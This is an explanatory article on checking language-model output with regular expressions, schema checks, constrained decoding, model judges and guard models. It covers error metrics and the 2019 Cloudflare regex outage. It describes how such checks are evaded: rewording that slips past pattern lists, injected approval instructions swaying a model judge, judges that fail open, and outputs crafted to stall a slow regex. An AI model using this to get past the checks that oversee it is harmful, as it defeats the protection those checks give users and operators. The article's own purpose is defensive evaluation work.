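# Checking the output of language models with regular expressions, model judges and self-reflection

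## What output validation is and how its errors are counted

Output validation means testing the text a large language model writes before a person or another program acts on it. A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large amount of text and writes by choosing one word, or piece of a word, after another. The choice usually involves chance, so the same request can produce different text. *Validating Outputs*, a tutorial by Cohere, a company that sells language models, describes a program that extracts the invoice number, merchant name and account number from a bank document. One run may return all three fields and the next only the invoice number, so software that needs the merchant name doesn't receive it.

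Security is another reason to test outputs. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, points out in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* that users can steer what a model writes through their prompts. A program that acts on the model's text without testing it therefore gives users indirect access to whatever the program can do.

The generator is the model whose output is being tested. A check is any procedure that takes an output and returns a verdict, such as pass, block or revise. Developers often use "guardrail" to mean a check that can intervene. In *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) define a guardrail as an algorithm that examines a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to act to reduce the risks in them. They exclude accuracy because they think benchmarks of the model should measure it. Some commercial products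 do check accuracy. For example, Databricks' manual *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a ready-made check for fabricated facts in the company's gateway to language models.

### Where a check sits

Suppose a customer asks a telephone company whether she can cancel, and a language model drafts a reply with three faults. The draft promises to refund her last payment of $120, which company policy rules out in her case. It quotes the full number of the bank account that will receive the money, which privacy rules forbid in email. It also gives her notice period as 30 days, but the notice period in her contract is 14 days.

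A check examines this draft before it reaches the customer. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a model classifies the incoming message and drafts an answer, which is checked before it goes to a human reviewer or an authorization step. The authorization step applies fixed business rules to the proposed action and ignores the draft's wording. If the check misses a careless promise, the wording is not checked again unless a person reads it.

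For systems that can pay a refund as well as promise one, OpenAI's developer documentation recommends an output check on text that is about to leave the system and a pause for human approval before side effects such as cancellations or edits.

The Databricks gateway runs output checks on the model's response before returning it to the program that requested it. If a check triggers, the program receives either an error message or the response with the offending text removed. The gateway also blocks the response when a check malfunctions, for instance by timing out or returning something unreadable. This keeps unchecked responses from getting through, but it also blocks some good responses for reasons unrelated to their content.

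The same check can also run without blocking responses. Databricks lets developers switch a check from "Enforce" to "Log", which records the verdict and leaves the response unchanged. Comet, a company that makes monitoring software, similarly distinguishes live checks, which cover every request and add delay, from later evaluation, which runs on stored records, often only a sample, and never alters a response. The telephone company can score last week's emails to learn how often its drafts promise refunds, but those emails have already been sent.

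Engineers disagree about which checks are suitable for live use. hamel.dev's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, part of an FAQ on testing AI applications, limits live checks to a few milliseconds and leaves slower methods for afterwards. A companion answer, hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, advises almost never using a slow or unpredictable model to block responses live. The Databricks gateway, however, uses a language model live and allows it two attempts of up to 15 seconds each. Whether such a delay is acceptable depends largely on how long the recipient can wait, since half a minute is long in a chat window but hardly matters for an email.

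### What each check could find in the email

A pattern check tests the characters of an output against fixed rules, usually regular expressions, which are a notation for describing strings such as "twelve digits in a row". A judge is a language model prompted or trained to give a verdict on an output. In reflection, the generator reviews its own output and may revise it. The table shows which faults in the email each method could detect in principle.

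| Fault | Pattern check | Judge | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of a refund | Only in wordings that someone has listed | In any wording, if its prompt contains the refund policy | In any wording, if the generator has the refund policy |
| Full account number | Yes, if a rule covers that format | Yes, if its prompt forbids account numbers | Yes, if the generator's instructions forbid them |
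| Wrong notice period | No, unless someone has written the correct figure into a rule | Only with the contract or another reliable source to compare | Only if the generator has the contract |

For the notice period, the information available to a check matters more than the type of check. A judge in the Databricks gateway receives only the text of a single message, without the generator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation or any attachments. If the company supplied the contract to the generator in one of those places, the judge can assess only whether "30 days" sounds plausible for a telephone contract, which it does. Reflection can avoid this gap because the generator may still have the contract in its context. But if the generator never had the contract and guessed the figure, reflection adds no information.

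### Four properties a check may test

A verdict of "pass" means little unless we know what the check tested. A check can test form, which is whether the output has the right structure, such as a subject line and a greeting, or the right fields in a database record. A schema check does this by confirming that the required fields are present and that types and values are allowed. Other checks look for forbidden content, such as the account number, or test factual correctness, such as whether the notice period is right. Finally, a check can test fitness for purpose, which is whether the output does the job it was meant to do. A polite reply with no account number, no promise and no false statement would still be useless if it didn't tell the customer whether she can cancel.

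An output can have the correct form and still leave out information, as an example in the Cohere tutorial shows, apparently unintentionally. A model extracts data from a doctor's note about a rash on a patient's "face & hair". Its first attempt gives the affected area as "Face & Head". The schema permits only one of four values (head, face, neck or chest), so the check rejects the answer and requests another. The second attempt gives "Face" and passes, although it omits the hair that the doctor mentioned.

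The refund promise is harder to classify. If the company forbids its drafting system to promise any refund, the promise is forbidden content. If some customers qualify for refunds, the check must determine whether this customer is one of them, which is a question of fact. How a company words its rule can therefore determine which checks can enforce it.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a generator that could produce any finite string of characters. They prove that a check with no errors exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every possible string whether it breaks the rule. A ban on listed phrasings is decidable, but truth in general is not, even for statements of arithmetic. Using a language model as the check does not remove this limit. However, the result concerns all possible strings,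 so it does not set a minimum error rate for ordinary use or prevent a program from looking up one customer's notice period.

### Misses, false blocks and the base rate

A check can make two kinds of error. A false block is a good output that the check rejects, and a miss is a bad output that it lets through. Amer and colleagues observe that avoiding only one kind is trivial, since a check can avoid every miss by blocking everything or every false block by passing everything. A figure for one kind of error is therefore of little use without a figure for the other.

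Two common measures of error detection are recall, the share of bad outputs that a check catches, and precision, the share of rejected outputs that are bad. Grynets and colleagues measured both for the pattern check in their email prototype, using 29 drafts with known labels. Recall was 0.688 and precision 0.733, and the check blocked 30.8% of the good drafts. Those rates are consistent with the check blocking 11 of 16 bad drafts and 4 of 13 good ones. The researchers wrote many of the drafts to get past the check's list of patterns, so these rates don't show how well the check would perform on ordinary mail.

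Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of outputs that are bad before any check acts. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are bad, a check that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones will block 90 bad outputs and 495 good ones, for a precision of about 15%.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
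| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 blocked outputs are actually bad, a precision of about 15%. The check is still useful, because it reduces the share of bad outputs from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 940 among those that pass. Catching every bad output would raise precision only to 17%, while cutting false blocks from 5% of good outputs to 1% would raise it to 48%. If 20% of outputs were bad instead of 1%, the same check with its original error rates would have a precision of 82%.

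Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here. A check that passed everything would be right 99% of the time, compared with about 95% for the check in the example.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, found a similar pattern with two real judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which violated a safety policy. The first judge had a recall of 0.76 but wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses, so its precision was only 0.32. The second flagged fewer responses and had better precision (0.41) and accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but it missed 36 of the 83 violations, while the first missed 20. The researchers prefer the first judge. They recommend averaging recall with the share of acceptable responses that a judge passes, because neither rate changes with the base rate.

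That average gives both rates equal weight, which suits the researchers because they are comparing models. A company deciding what to block may want to weight them differently. hamel.dev suggests that misses may matter more in medical advice and false blocks more in creative writing. For the telephone company, a false block takes a few minutes of an employee's time, while a miss could cost $120 and lead to a complaint to the privacy regulator.

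### When "positive" means correct

Published figures for precision and recall do not all measure the same thing. Studies of answer verifiers, programs that compare a model's answer (usually to a mathematics problem) with a known correct one, generally treat correct answers as the positive class. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average recall of 86% for rule-based verifiers, meaning that they accepted 86% of the correct answers and wrongly rejected the other 14% (false blocks). This recall does not measure the share of wrong answers the verifiers caught. Their precision was more than 99%, so nearly all the answers they accepted were correct.

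Sources also use "false positive" in opposite senses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses it for a miss, where a verifier accepts a wrong answer, while hamel.dev uses it for a false block, where a check blocks a good output.

Converting from one convention to the other can change the numbers greatly. For example, if 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, a verifier with 86% recall and 99% precision, as Huang and colleagues define them, accepts 774 correct answers and about 8 wrong ones. It rejects 126 correct answers and about 92 wrong ones. As an error detector, it therefore has 92% recall but only 42% precision.

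Precision depends on the share of answers that are correct under either convention. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two language models used as verifiers to train other models. The smaller verifier had lower precision, but the two graded answers from different models, so some of the gap may come from how often those answers were correct rather than from the verifiers.

### Agreement beyond chance

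Often there is no answer key, and researchers compare a judge's verdicts with those of a human. The obvious measure is how often the two agree, but two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention to the outputs. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

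A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose a judge and a human each pass 90% of outputs and agree on 90% of all outputs. By chance, both would pass an output 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would reject it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

Counting cases helps explain the drop from 90% to 0.44. Out of 100 outputs, these two raters both pass 85 and both reject 5. They disagree on the other 10, with 5 rejected only by the human and 5 only by the judge. So the judge rejects only 5 of the 10 outputs that the human rejects.

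Published tests of model judges show this gap between raw agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study in which a judge and experts had 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that the size of the gap varies with the test. GPT-5.4 agreed with the reference labels on 81% of items in JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers, and its kappa was 0.61. On RewardBench, its raw agreement was 94% and its kappa was 0.88.

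Kappa is hard to interpret when bad outputs are very rare. If a human rejects one output in 100 and a judge rejects a different one, they agree on 98% of cases, but kappa is −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by AI coding agents, reports the same value for Gemini-3-Flash as a judge on a category with few violations. The same judge scored 0.85 on a category about reading files. A kappa near zero can therefore mean that the judge is poor or that the sample had too few bad outputs to tell.

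Kappa also measures only whether two raters agree, and Collot and colleagues argue that it is the wrong tool when the true answers are available. If the judge and the human reviewer both wrongly believe that telephone contracts have a 30-day notice period, they both pass the email, and their agreement counts in the judge's favor.

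## Regular expressions and other pattern checks

A regular expression defines a set of strings. Most characters match themselves, according to the Python documentation's *re* page, so the expression `refund` matches those six letters. A few characters have special meanings, which let a short expression cover many strings. A pattern check usually blocks an output that contains a match.

Here is a simple expression for a 16-digit card number:

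`\b\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}\b`

| Piece | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `\b` | A word boundary, meaning the point where a run of letters, digits and underscores begins or ends |
| `\d` | One digit |
| `{4}` | Exactly four of the item before it |
| `[ -]` | One character, either a space or a hyphen |
| `?` | Makes the item before it optional |

The matching program, called an engine, starts at the first character of the text and compares it with the expression piece by piece. If a piece doesn't fit, the engine starts again from the next character. In "Card: 4111 1111 1111 1111", every attempt fails until the engine reaches the first 4, where every piece fits. A run of 17 digits doesn't match because there is no word boundary between the sixteenth and the seventeenth. The expression also misses "card4111111111111111" because there is no word boundary between a letter and a digit.

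Developers also have to choose between searching the text for a pattern and requiring the whole text to match it. A search suits an email, where a card number could appear anywhere. A database field that should contain only a card number needs a full match, because a search would accept "4111 1111 1111 1111, expired". Python provides the `fullmatch` function for this.

### What a pattern can decide

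A regular expression engine determines exactly whether a text contains a string from the set the pattern describes, and it gives the same result every time. But the set only approximates what the pattern's writer wants to find. An expression meant to find promises of refunds by matching "guarantee" followed closely by "refund" will also match "We cannot guarantee a refund", as well as a reply that quotes a customer's complaint that someone guaranteed a refund. An expression for a number followed by "days" matches both "14 days" and "30 days", regardless of the number in the contract.

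A regular expression in the original sense can't check that brackets nested to any depth are all closed, and this limit is mathematical. Such an expression is equivalent to a machine that reads one character at a time and has a fixed number of states and no other memory. Suppose a machine with 50 states is meant to accept a text only if every opening bracket has a closing one. There are 51 possible counts from 0 to 50 opening brackets, so at least two of them, say 20 and 35, must leave the machine in the same state. It then responds identically to whatever follows, so if it accepts 20 opening brackets followed by 20 closing ones, it also wrongly accepts 35 followed by 20.

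A regular expression can handle nesting up to a depth fixed in advance, and some engines, such as Perl's, add features that go beyond the original definition of regular expressions. A parser, a program written to read a particular format, is usually easier to use for nested data.

### Checksums

A 16-digit order number has the same format as a card number. A checksum can often tell them apart because it tests a relation between the digits. Card numbers use the Luhn algorithm, which doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The number is valid if the total ends in 0. In the standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are 8 and seven 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight digits are all 1s, so the total is 30 and the number passes.

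Changing any single digit of a valid card number makes it fail the Luhn test. A random number passes one time in ten, so applying the test after the pattern would rule out about nine in ten order numbers. Passing doesn't show that a card exists or whose it is. The test can also cause a miss. If the generator copies a real card number with one digit wrong, the number fails the test and the email goes out with 15 correct digits. Other kinds of number need their own formulas, such as the one for the check digits in an IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers.

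### Schema checks and constrained decoding

Schema checks apply to structured output. Suppose the telephone company's system also produces a record for each cancellation request, in JSON, a common text format for named fields:

```
{
  "may_cancel": true,
  "notice_period_days": 30,
  "refund_due": 0
}
```

The schema requires all three fields. The first must be true or false, the second a whole number from 0 to 90, and the third a number no lower than 0. This object meets every requirement but is wrong, because the notice period in the customer's contract is 14 days, not 30. A stricter schema that permitted only the notice periods the company uses would still accept 30 if some other customers have that period.

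A judge's verdict can also be well formed but wrong. In *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a programming guide from the workflow software company Temporal, a model must classify messages by filling in fixed fields, so its answer is always well formed. In the sample output, the model labels a product review "safe" although it contains an email address, which the privacy policy forbids. "Safe" is a valid value in the schema, and only a separate pattern rule changes the verdict to "block".

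Fields can also meet a formal requirement without containing anything. Grynets and colleagues found that a string of blanks satisfied a minimum-length rule in their email prototype that was meant to ensure the field had content. Another schema in the prototype dropped any field it didn't recognize, so attachments to incoming emails disappeared without an error message. The researchers recommend rejecting unknown fields during development, when someone is likely to notice.

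A schema check acts once the model has finished writing. Constrained decoding acts while it writes. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token, meaning every word or piece of a word that could come next. A separate program keeps track of how far the output has got through the schema and removes each token that could not lead to a valid result. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to 1:

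new probability = old probability / total probability of the permitted tokens

Constraining the output to a schema guarantees its form, provided the model finishes before it reaches its length limit, but it can also make the content worse. For example, a generator that has never seen the contract might reach the value of `notice_period_days` and give a probability of 60% to `null`, which marks a missing value in JSON, 25% to 30 and 15% to 14. The schema requires a whole number, so the program removes `null`, and the probability of 30 rises to 0.25 / 0.40, or 62.5%. The constraint has replaced the most likely output, which marked the figure as missing, with a guess that looks confident. A schema that permits `null` avoids this.

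Grynets and colleagues check the model's response after it is generated in another of their prototypes, which translates database code. They note that a failed check can mean generating the answer again. They considered Outlines, a tool that enforces a schema during generation, but did not integrate it. For the email prototype, they chose the Instructor library, which gives the model the list of permitted labels and retries if the answer breaks the schema. No answer broke the schema in the runs they observed, so the retry remains untested.

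### An experiment with 29 email drafts

The pattern check in that email prototype is the best documented case of how such checks fail. Grynets and colleagues at the software company EPAM built it using only regular expressions and lists of phrases to look for personal data and forbidden promises. Its error rates on the 29 labelled drafts are consistent with 5 misses and 4 false blocks.

Every miss came from formatting or wording that the patterns did not cover. One draft contained an IBAN in lowercase letters, and another a card number with dots between the groups. Two more made forbidden promises in phrases that were not on the list: "we'll guarantee" and "I assure you that you will be fully reimbursed". The false blocks all involved harmless numbers that looked like sensitive ones. The check mistook a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number for card numbers, and a support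 ticket in the form 123-45-6789 for a national insurance number.

Besides the drafts written to get around the check's list, the set included at least ten plain violations and eight plainly clean drafts. If the check judged all 18 plain drafts correctly, which fits the researchers' description of the errors, it caught only one of the six disguised violations and passed only one of the five harmless lookalikes. Its overall score would then depend heavily on the mix of plain and hard drafts, and nobody has yet measured that mix in ordinary mail for this system.

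### Why loosening a pattern has a price

When a check misses an output it should have blocked, the obvious response is to widen the pattern. The wider pattern blocks everything the old one did and more, so misses cannot increase and false blocks cannot decrease. Narrowing a pattern has the opposite effect.

The card expression shows both effects. Replacing `[ -]` with `[ .-]` allows dots between the groups, as in one of the drafts that the EPAM check missed. The table compares the original expression, the looser one, and the looser one followed by a Luhn test.

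| Text | Correct verdict | Original | Dots allowed | Dots allowed, then Luhn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Card number 4111.1111.1111.1111 | Block | Pass | Block | Block |
| Order number 2026120400317745 | Pass | Block | Block | Pass |
| Part number 2026.1204.0031.7745 | Pass | Pass | Block | Pass |

Allowing dots lets the pattern catch the number it missed, but it also blocks another harmless one. The Luhn test then clears both harmless numbers because their digits give a total of 54, which isn't a multiple of 10. It can do this because it uses the values of the digits, not just the shape of the string.

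Some patterns can be widened with almost no increase in false positives. If the company's legitimate mail never contains four groups of four digits separated by dots, allowing dots adds none. Ignoring case when matching IBANs probably adds few, although a long lowercase tracking code could fit the wider pattern.

Promises are harder to check because they have no equivalent of a checksum. An expression that covers "assure", "guarantee", "promise" and "reimburse" in any order will catch many more promises of refunds. It will also catch sentences that a careful employee might write, such as "I can assure you that we have passed your request to the team that decides on reimbursement".

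### Languages other than English

A list of English phrases won't catch their German equivalents in an email. Translating the list only partly solves this, because German can split a verb in two. In "Wir zahlen Ihnen den letzten Betrag zurück" ("We will pay you back the last amount"), the verb is *zurückzahlen*, but its two parts are separated and in reverse order, so a search for the dictionary form finds nothing.

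Even patterns for numbers depend on the language of the text and the programming language of the check. In Python, `\d` matches a decimal digit in any script by default, including the Arabic digits ١٢٣. In JavaScript, it matches only 0 to 9, according to *Character class escape*, a page in MDN's reference for web developers. A pattern that uses `\d` to find card numbers in Python will therefore miss those written in Arabic digits if it is reused in JavaScript.

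Chinese text produces the opposite result. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a card number may directly follow the characters for "card number", as in 卡号4111111111111111. Python counts Chinese characters as word characters, so `\b` doesn't match before the 4 and the pattern misses the card. In JavaScript, `\w` covers only unaccented Latin letters, digits and the underscore, so `\b` matches there and the pattern catches the card. One fix in Python is to replace the `\b` at the start with `(?<!\d)` and the one at the end with `(?!\d)`, which require that no other digit is next to the number.

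A match can also lead to an error in a later step. Microsoft (2004) describes .NET programs that use `\d` to confirm that a text contains only digits and then convert the text to a number. Arabic-Indic digits pass the check, but the conversion fails.

### Keeping the list up to date

Someone has to maintain the patterns. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had 3,868 rules in its managed firewall in the summer of 2019. Its engineers had handled 476 requests to change those rules in 60 days, or about one every three hours (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*). A list of forbidden phrases for customer email should change far more slowly, because it doesn't have to keep up with attackers who look for new weaknesses. But it will need new entries when the company changes a policy or adds a product, and perhaps when it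 replaces the generator with a model that words its promises differently.

A company can test a new rule before letting it block anything. Cloudflare's "simulate" mode runs a rule on real traffic, lets everything through and counts the errors. Reviewers' corrections are also a source of new patterns, since each one shows a miss or a false block. Grynets and colleagues planned to collect these corrections for their prototype but never built that part, so they still test with examples they wrote themselves.

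### Catastrophic backtracking

A badly written expression can also take so long to run that it stops everything else. Many engines work by backtracking, which means they make a choice, continue until something fails, then go back and try another. Graham-Cumming explains this with the expression `.*.*=.*`, where `.*` matches any number of characters and takes as many as it can. On the text "x=x", the first `.*` takes all three characters and leaves nothing for the equals sign, so the engine gives back one character and tries again. It needs 23 steps to find the match, and 555 if there are 20 x's after the equals sign.

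Failed matches take more steps than successful ones, because the engine must try every possibility before giving up. If the expression also requires a semicolon at the end, the engine takes 5,353 steps to reject the text with 20 x's. Repetition inside repetition takes even more steps. The expression `(a+)+b` looks for groups of the letter a followed by a b, and there are more than 500 million ways to divide 30 a's into groups. If the b is missing, a simple backtracking engine tries them all, and each additional a doubles the work.

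On July 2, 2019, at 13:42 UTC, a Cloudflare engineer released a small change to the rules that detect cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. One of the new expressions contained `.*(?:.*=.*)`, which behaves like the example above. The change reached the whole network within seconds and overloaded the processors that handled web traffic. Visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites saw error pages, and a colleague told Graham-Cumming that the company had lost 80% of its traffic. The engineers identified the firewall as the cause at 14:00 and switched it off worldwide at 14:07. Traffic was back to normal by 14:09, 27 minutes after the release, and the firewall was running again at 14:52.

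Cloudflare had tested the rule by sending a large collection of requests through the firewall to confirm that it blocked attacks and let ordinary requests pass, but the tests did not measure processor use. Some weeks earlier, engineers had also mistakenly removed a protection against runaway expressions. The new rule was in simulate mode and could not block anything, but the firewall still had to run it. Graham-Cumming lists 11 causes, including a procedure that let rule changes go out everywhere at once, which Cloudflare did not allow for its other software.

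Engines without this weakness have existed for decades. In 1968 Ken Thompson published a method that keeps track of every place in the expression that the text so far could have reached. It processes each character once, so the running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. After the outage, Cloudflare decided to move to one of two engines that guarantee their running time, RE2 or the one for the programming language Rust. But neither supports some of the newer notation, including the `(?<!\d)` condition that fixes the card pattern for Chinese.

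A slow regular expression is also a security problem when it checks a language model's output, because users can influence what the model writes. Someone who learned which text slows the expression down could ask the model to produce it. A time limit on each check contains the damage, but the developer then has to decide whether an email should pass if its check times out.

### What pattern checks do well

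A pattern check gives the same result on the same text every time, as long as the engine and the rules stay the same. Grynets and colleagues confirmed this for their check by running it again. A well-written expression also scans an email in a small fraction of a millisecond, without calling a model, so it is practical for a company to test every output.

When a pattern check blocks something, a person can see why. In Temporal's sample, the rule records that the message "contains email address (privacy policy violation)" and keeps the model's original reasoning next to it. The check in the EPAM experiment attached a reason code to its verdicts, and the researchers scored the accuracy of those codes at 1.000. An employee who receives a blocked draft can find the number or phrase that triggered the rule and decide whether it matters. If the block was a mistake, an engineer knows which expression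 to change.

The result doesn't depend on a model's judgment, either. An email that tells the checker to approve it may influence a language model, but a regular expression searches that instruction like any other text. People can still get around a pattern by rewording, as the 29 drafts show, but adding instructions won't stop the pattern from matching a string it covers.

Fixed rules with few possible inputs can be tested completely. The authorization step in the email prototype considers only a few things, such as the type of action and the department. Grynets and colleagues ran it on every combination of action type, department and escalation setting, including unknown values, and added hostile draft text. It never allowed an action whose recipient was outside the company. They had to correct the rule once, because an earlier version rejected any proposal that contained an external address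 and so blocked a legitimate request to open a support ticket.

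## Language models as judges of output

A model judge can recognize a promise of a refund even when nobody has listed its wording, because language models learn many ways of expressing the same thing. But the judge's verdict is also the output of a language model, so it can change from one run to the next, be in a format that the program reading it can't parse, or be wrong.

### From prompt to verdict

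A general-purpose model becomes a judge through its prompt. This one would check the telephone company's cancellation email for a refund that the company does not owe:

```
Decide whether the draft reply breaks the refund policy.

Policy: We refund a payment only if we charged it by mistake.
Account history: [text of the account history]
Draft reply: [text of the draft]

Explain your reasoning. Then answer in this format:
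{"explanation": "...", "answer": "breaks_policy" or "follows_policy"}
```

The first line is the instruction, the policy is the criterion, and the account history and the draft are the material. The last two lines set the format of the verdict. A program fills in the bracketed parts, sends the prompt to the model, extracts the answer from the response and blocks the email if the answer is "breaks_policy".

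The prompt asks for the explanation first so that the model, which writes one token after another, can use it to reach a verdict rather than to justify one already given. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general-purpose models as judges with five kinds of prompt. A basic prompt that put the verdict first did slightly worse on average than one that put it last, especially with smaller models.

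A judge's verdict can be hard to extract from its response. Biskupski and Kleber found that most models could include a valid JSON object somewhere in their response, but only a few consistently returned the object and nothing else. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets, so the researchers wrote a more tolerant parser for it. Several judges answered "somewhat_similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not_similar".

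Some models also refused to judge harmful material, which left no verdict to extract. Seven of the 37 models failed the first stage because fewer than 90% of their responses contained valid JSON. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats verdict parsing and the handling of parsing failures as part of a judge's reliability.

### Weights, thresholds and unreadable verdicts

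A judge can also give scores, which a program then compares with a threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge*, part of the manual for the language model gateway LiteLLM, describes such a check. The developer writes one or more criteria and gives them weights that must add up to 100. LiteLLM sends the judge the conversation and the generator's response. For each criterion, the verdict contains a score from 0 to 100, a reason and a pass or fail. It also contains a weighted overall score. By default, LiteLLM blocks the response if the overall score is below 80.

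The manual's sample configuration gives a weight of 60 to "Is the response helpful and correct?" and 40 to professionalism and politeness. Suppose the judge notices that the cancellation email makes a refund promise the company can't keep, but still gives it 70 on the first criterion because the rest of the email is useful. If it gives 100 for tone, that raises the overall score to 82 (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100), and the email goes out. Marking the first criterion as failed would not help, because only the overall score can trigger a block. The company could avoid this by setting up a separate guardrail with the refund policy as its only criterion.

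A different weakness arises when a judge forms its own overall impression, which may not follow from the criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how much of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts the stated criteria could explain. Part of that variation remained unexplained because judges departed from their rubrics.

If the judge fails or returns something LiteLLM can't parse, LiteLLM logs a warning and lets the response through, whereas the Databricks gateway blocks it. Letting responses through keeps a customer service system running when the judge is down. But some models refuse to judge harmful material, so a gateway that passes every response without a readable verdict may pass some of the worst ones. Developers who use LiteLLM to judge output should therefore count the failed verdicts and look at the corresponding responses.

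### Scoring one output or comparing two

A live check usually determines whether to send a single draft, so the judge must give a score or a yes-or-no verdict. Other judges compare two outputs and pick the better one, which helps a developer choose between two drafts or two generators. A comparison does not show whether either output is acceptable, because the judge picks one even if both wrongly promise a refund.

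A judge comparing two answers can also pick a winner when it scores them almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of answers to 29 questions and also score each answer separately from 1 to 10. The two scores in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges usually picked a winner. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so the gap would be larger for an ordinary mixture of good and bad answers.

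Preferences from comparisons may not form a consistent order, since a judge can prefer summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar looked for such cycles in a collection of machine-written summaries. On average, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups of three summaries formed a cycle, but 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one. A document with many summaries has many chances for a cycle, because ten summaries contain 120 different groups of three.

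Scores avoid circular rankings, since numbers always have an order, but they are noisy too. In Yagubyan's test, the 95% margin of error for a single score was ±1.2 points on a ten-point scale. If the threshold is 8, a draft that averages close to 8 can pass on one run and fail on the next.

### Judging with and without a reference answer

Judging is much easier with a reference answer, because the judge only has to decide whether two texts agree. Without one, it relies on what it learned in training and on the material in the prompt. Reference answers are common in tests of language models but rare in live use, where a generator is needed because the correct reply isn't already available. A source document can partly replace a reference answer, as the contract does for the notice period.

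Some rules, such as those of the form "if X, do Y", are impossible to judge from the output alone. Suppose a company tells its generator to mention a refund whenever a customer qualifies for one, and a draft doesn't mention any. A judge that sees only the draft cannot tell whether the customer doesn't qualify or the generator failed to follow the rule. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) excludes conditional rules from its study for this reason, but companies' instructions contain many of them, so developers need to give the judge the facts on which each condition depends.

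### Trained guard models

Guard models are judges that developers train to make safety decisions, instead of relying on a prompt to instruct them. Developers start with an existing language model and adjust its parameters, the numbers it learned earlier, using many correctly labeled examples. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, answers either "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds a code for the kind of harm, such as violent crime or hate. The output is only a few tokens long, so it is quick to generate and easy to parse. Developers can also set a threshold on the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe".

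A guard model gives only a short answer, so an employee who receives a blocked draft learns the category of harm but not the reason. Its training also limits it to the kinds of harm its developers had in mind. A refund promise, for example, isn't a crime or an insult, so it falls outside a standard list of harms.

Biskupski and Kleber tested how well models trained to judge output apply a user's own criteria. They gave four guard models six kinds of undesired content to find, including material that could damage a brand's reputation. They also tested Prometheus 2, which was trained to grade output by criteria that the user supplies. On average, each of the five did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a general-purpose model of similar size with a basic prompt. The two versions of Google's ShieldGemma performed about as well as random guessing, and Llama Guard 3 struggled to detect brand damage.

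This was a hard test for models built for narrower tasks. IBM's Granite 3 Guardian beat the general model in four of the six categories, all of which fell within its intended use. The researchers suspect that Prometheus 2 did worse because they asked for a yes-or-no verdict, a format absent from its training, and mostly didn't supply the reference answers it relies on.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, to classify content, but the developer writes the policy and includes it in the prompt. The model reasons about the policy before it answers. The telephone company could therefore give it the refund policy and change that policy later without retraining the model. The reasoning makes each verdict slower than a one-word answer. Biskupski and Kleber did not test this model, so their results don't show whether it handles unusual criteria better than the older guard models.

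### Agreement with people

The case for using language models as judges rests largely on a 2023 result. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which judges choose the better of two answers to the same questions. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. This made it plausible to replace expensive human graders with a model.

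Norman and colleagues repeated that kind of test on a much larger scale in March and April 2026. Their 21 judges came from nine providers and ranged from GPT-4o to models new that spring, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons), JudgeBench (350) and RewardBench (2,981). Including repetitions and changes in the order of the answers, they made about 541,000 judgments.

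On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with people was between 79% and 85%, and models three years newer than GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 had. Cohen's kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51, which is 33.8 to 41.3 points below raw agreement. The average gap between the two measures was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

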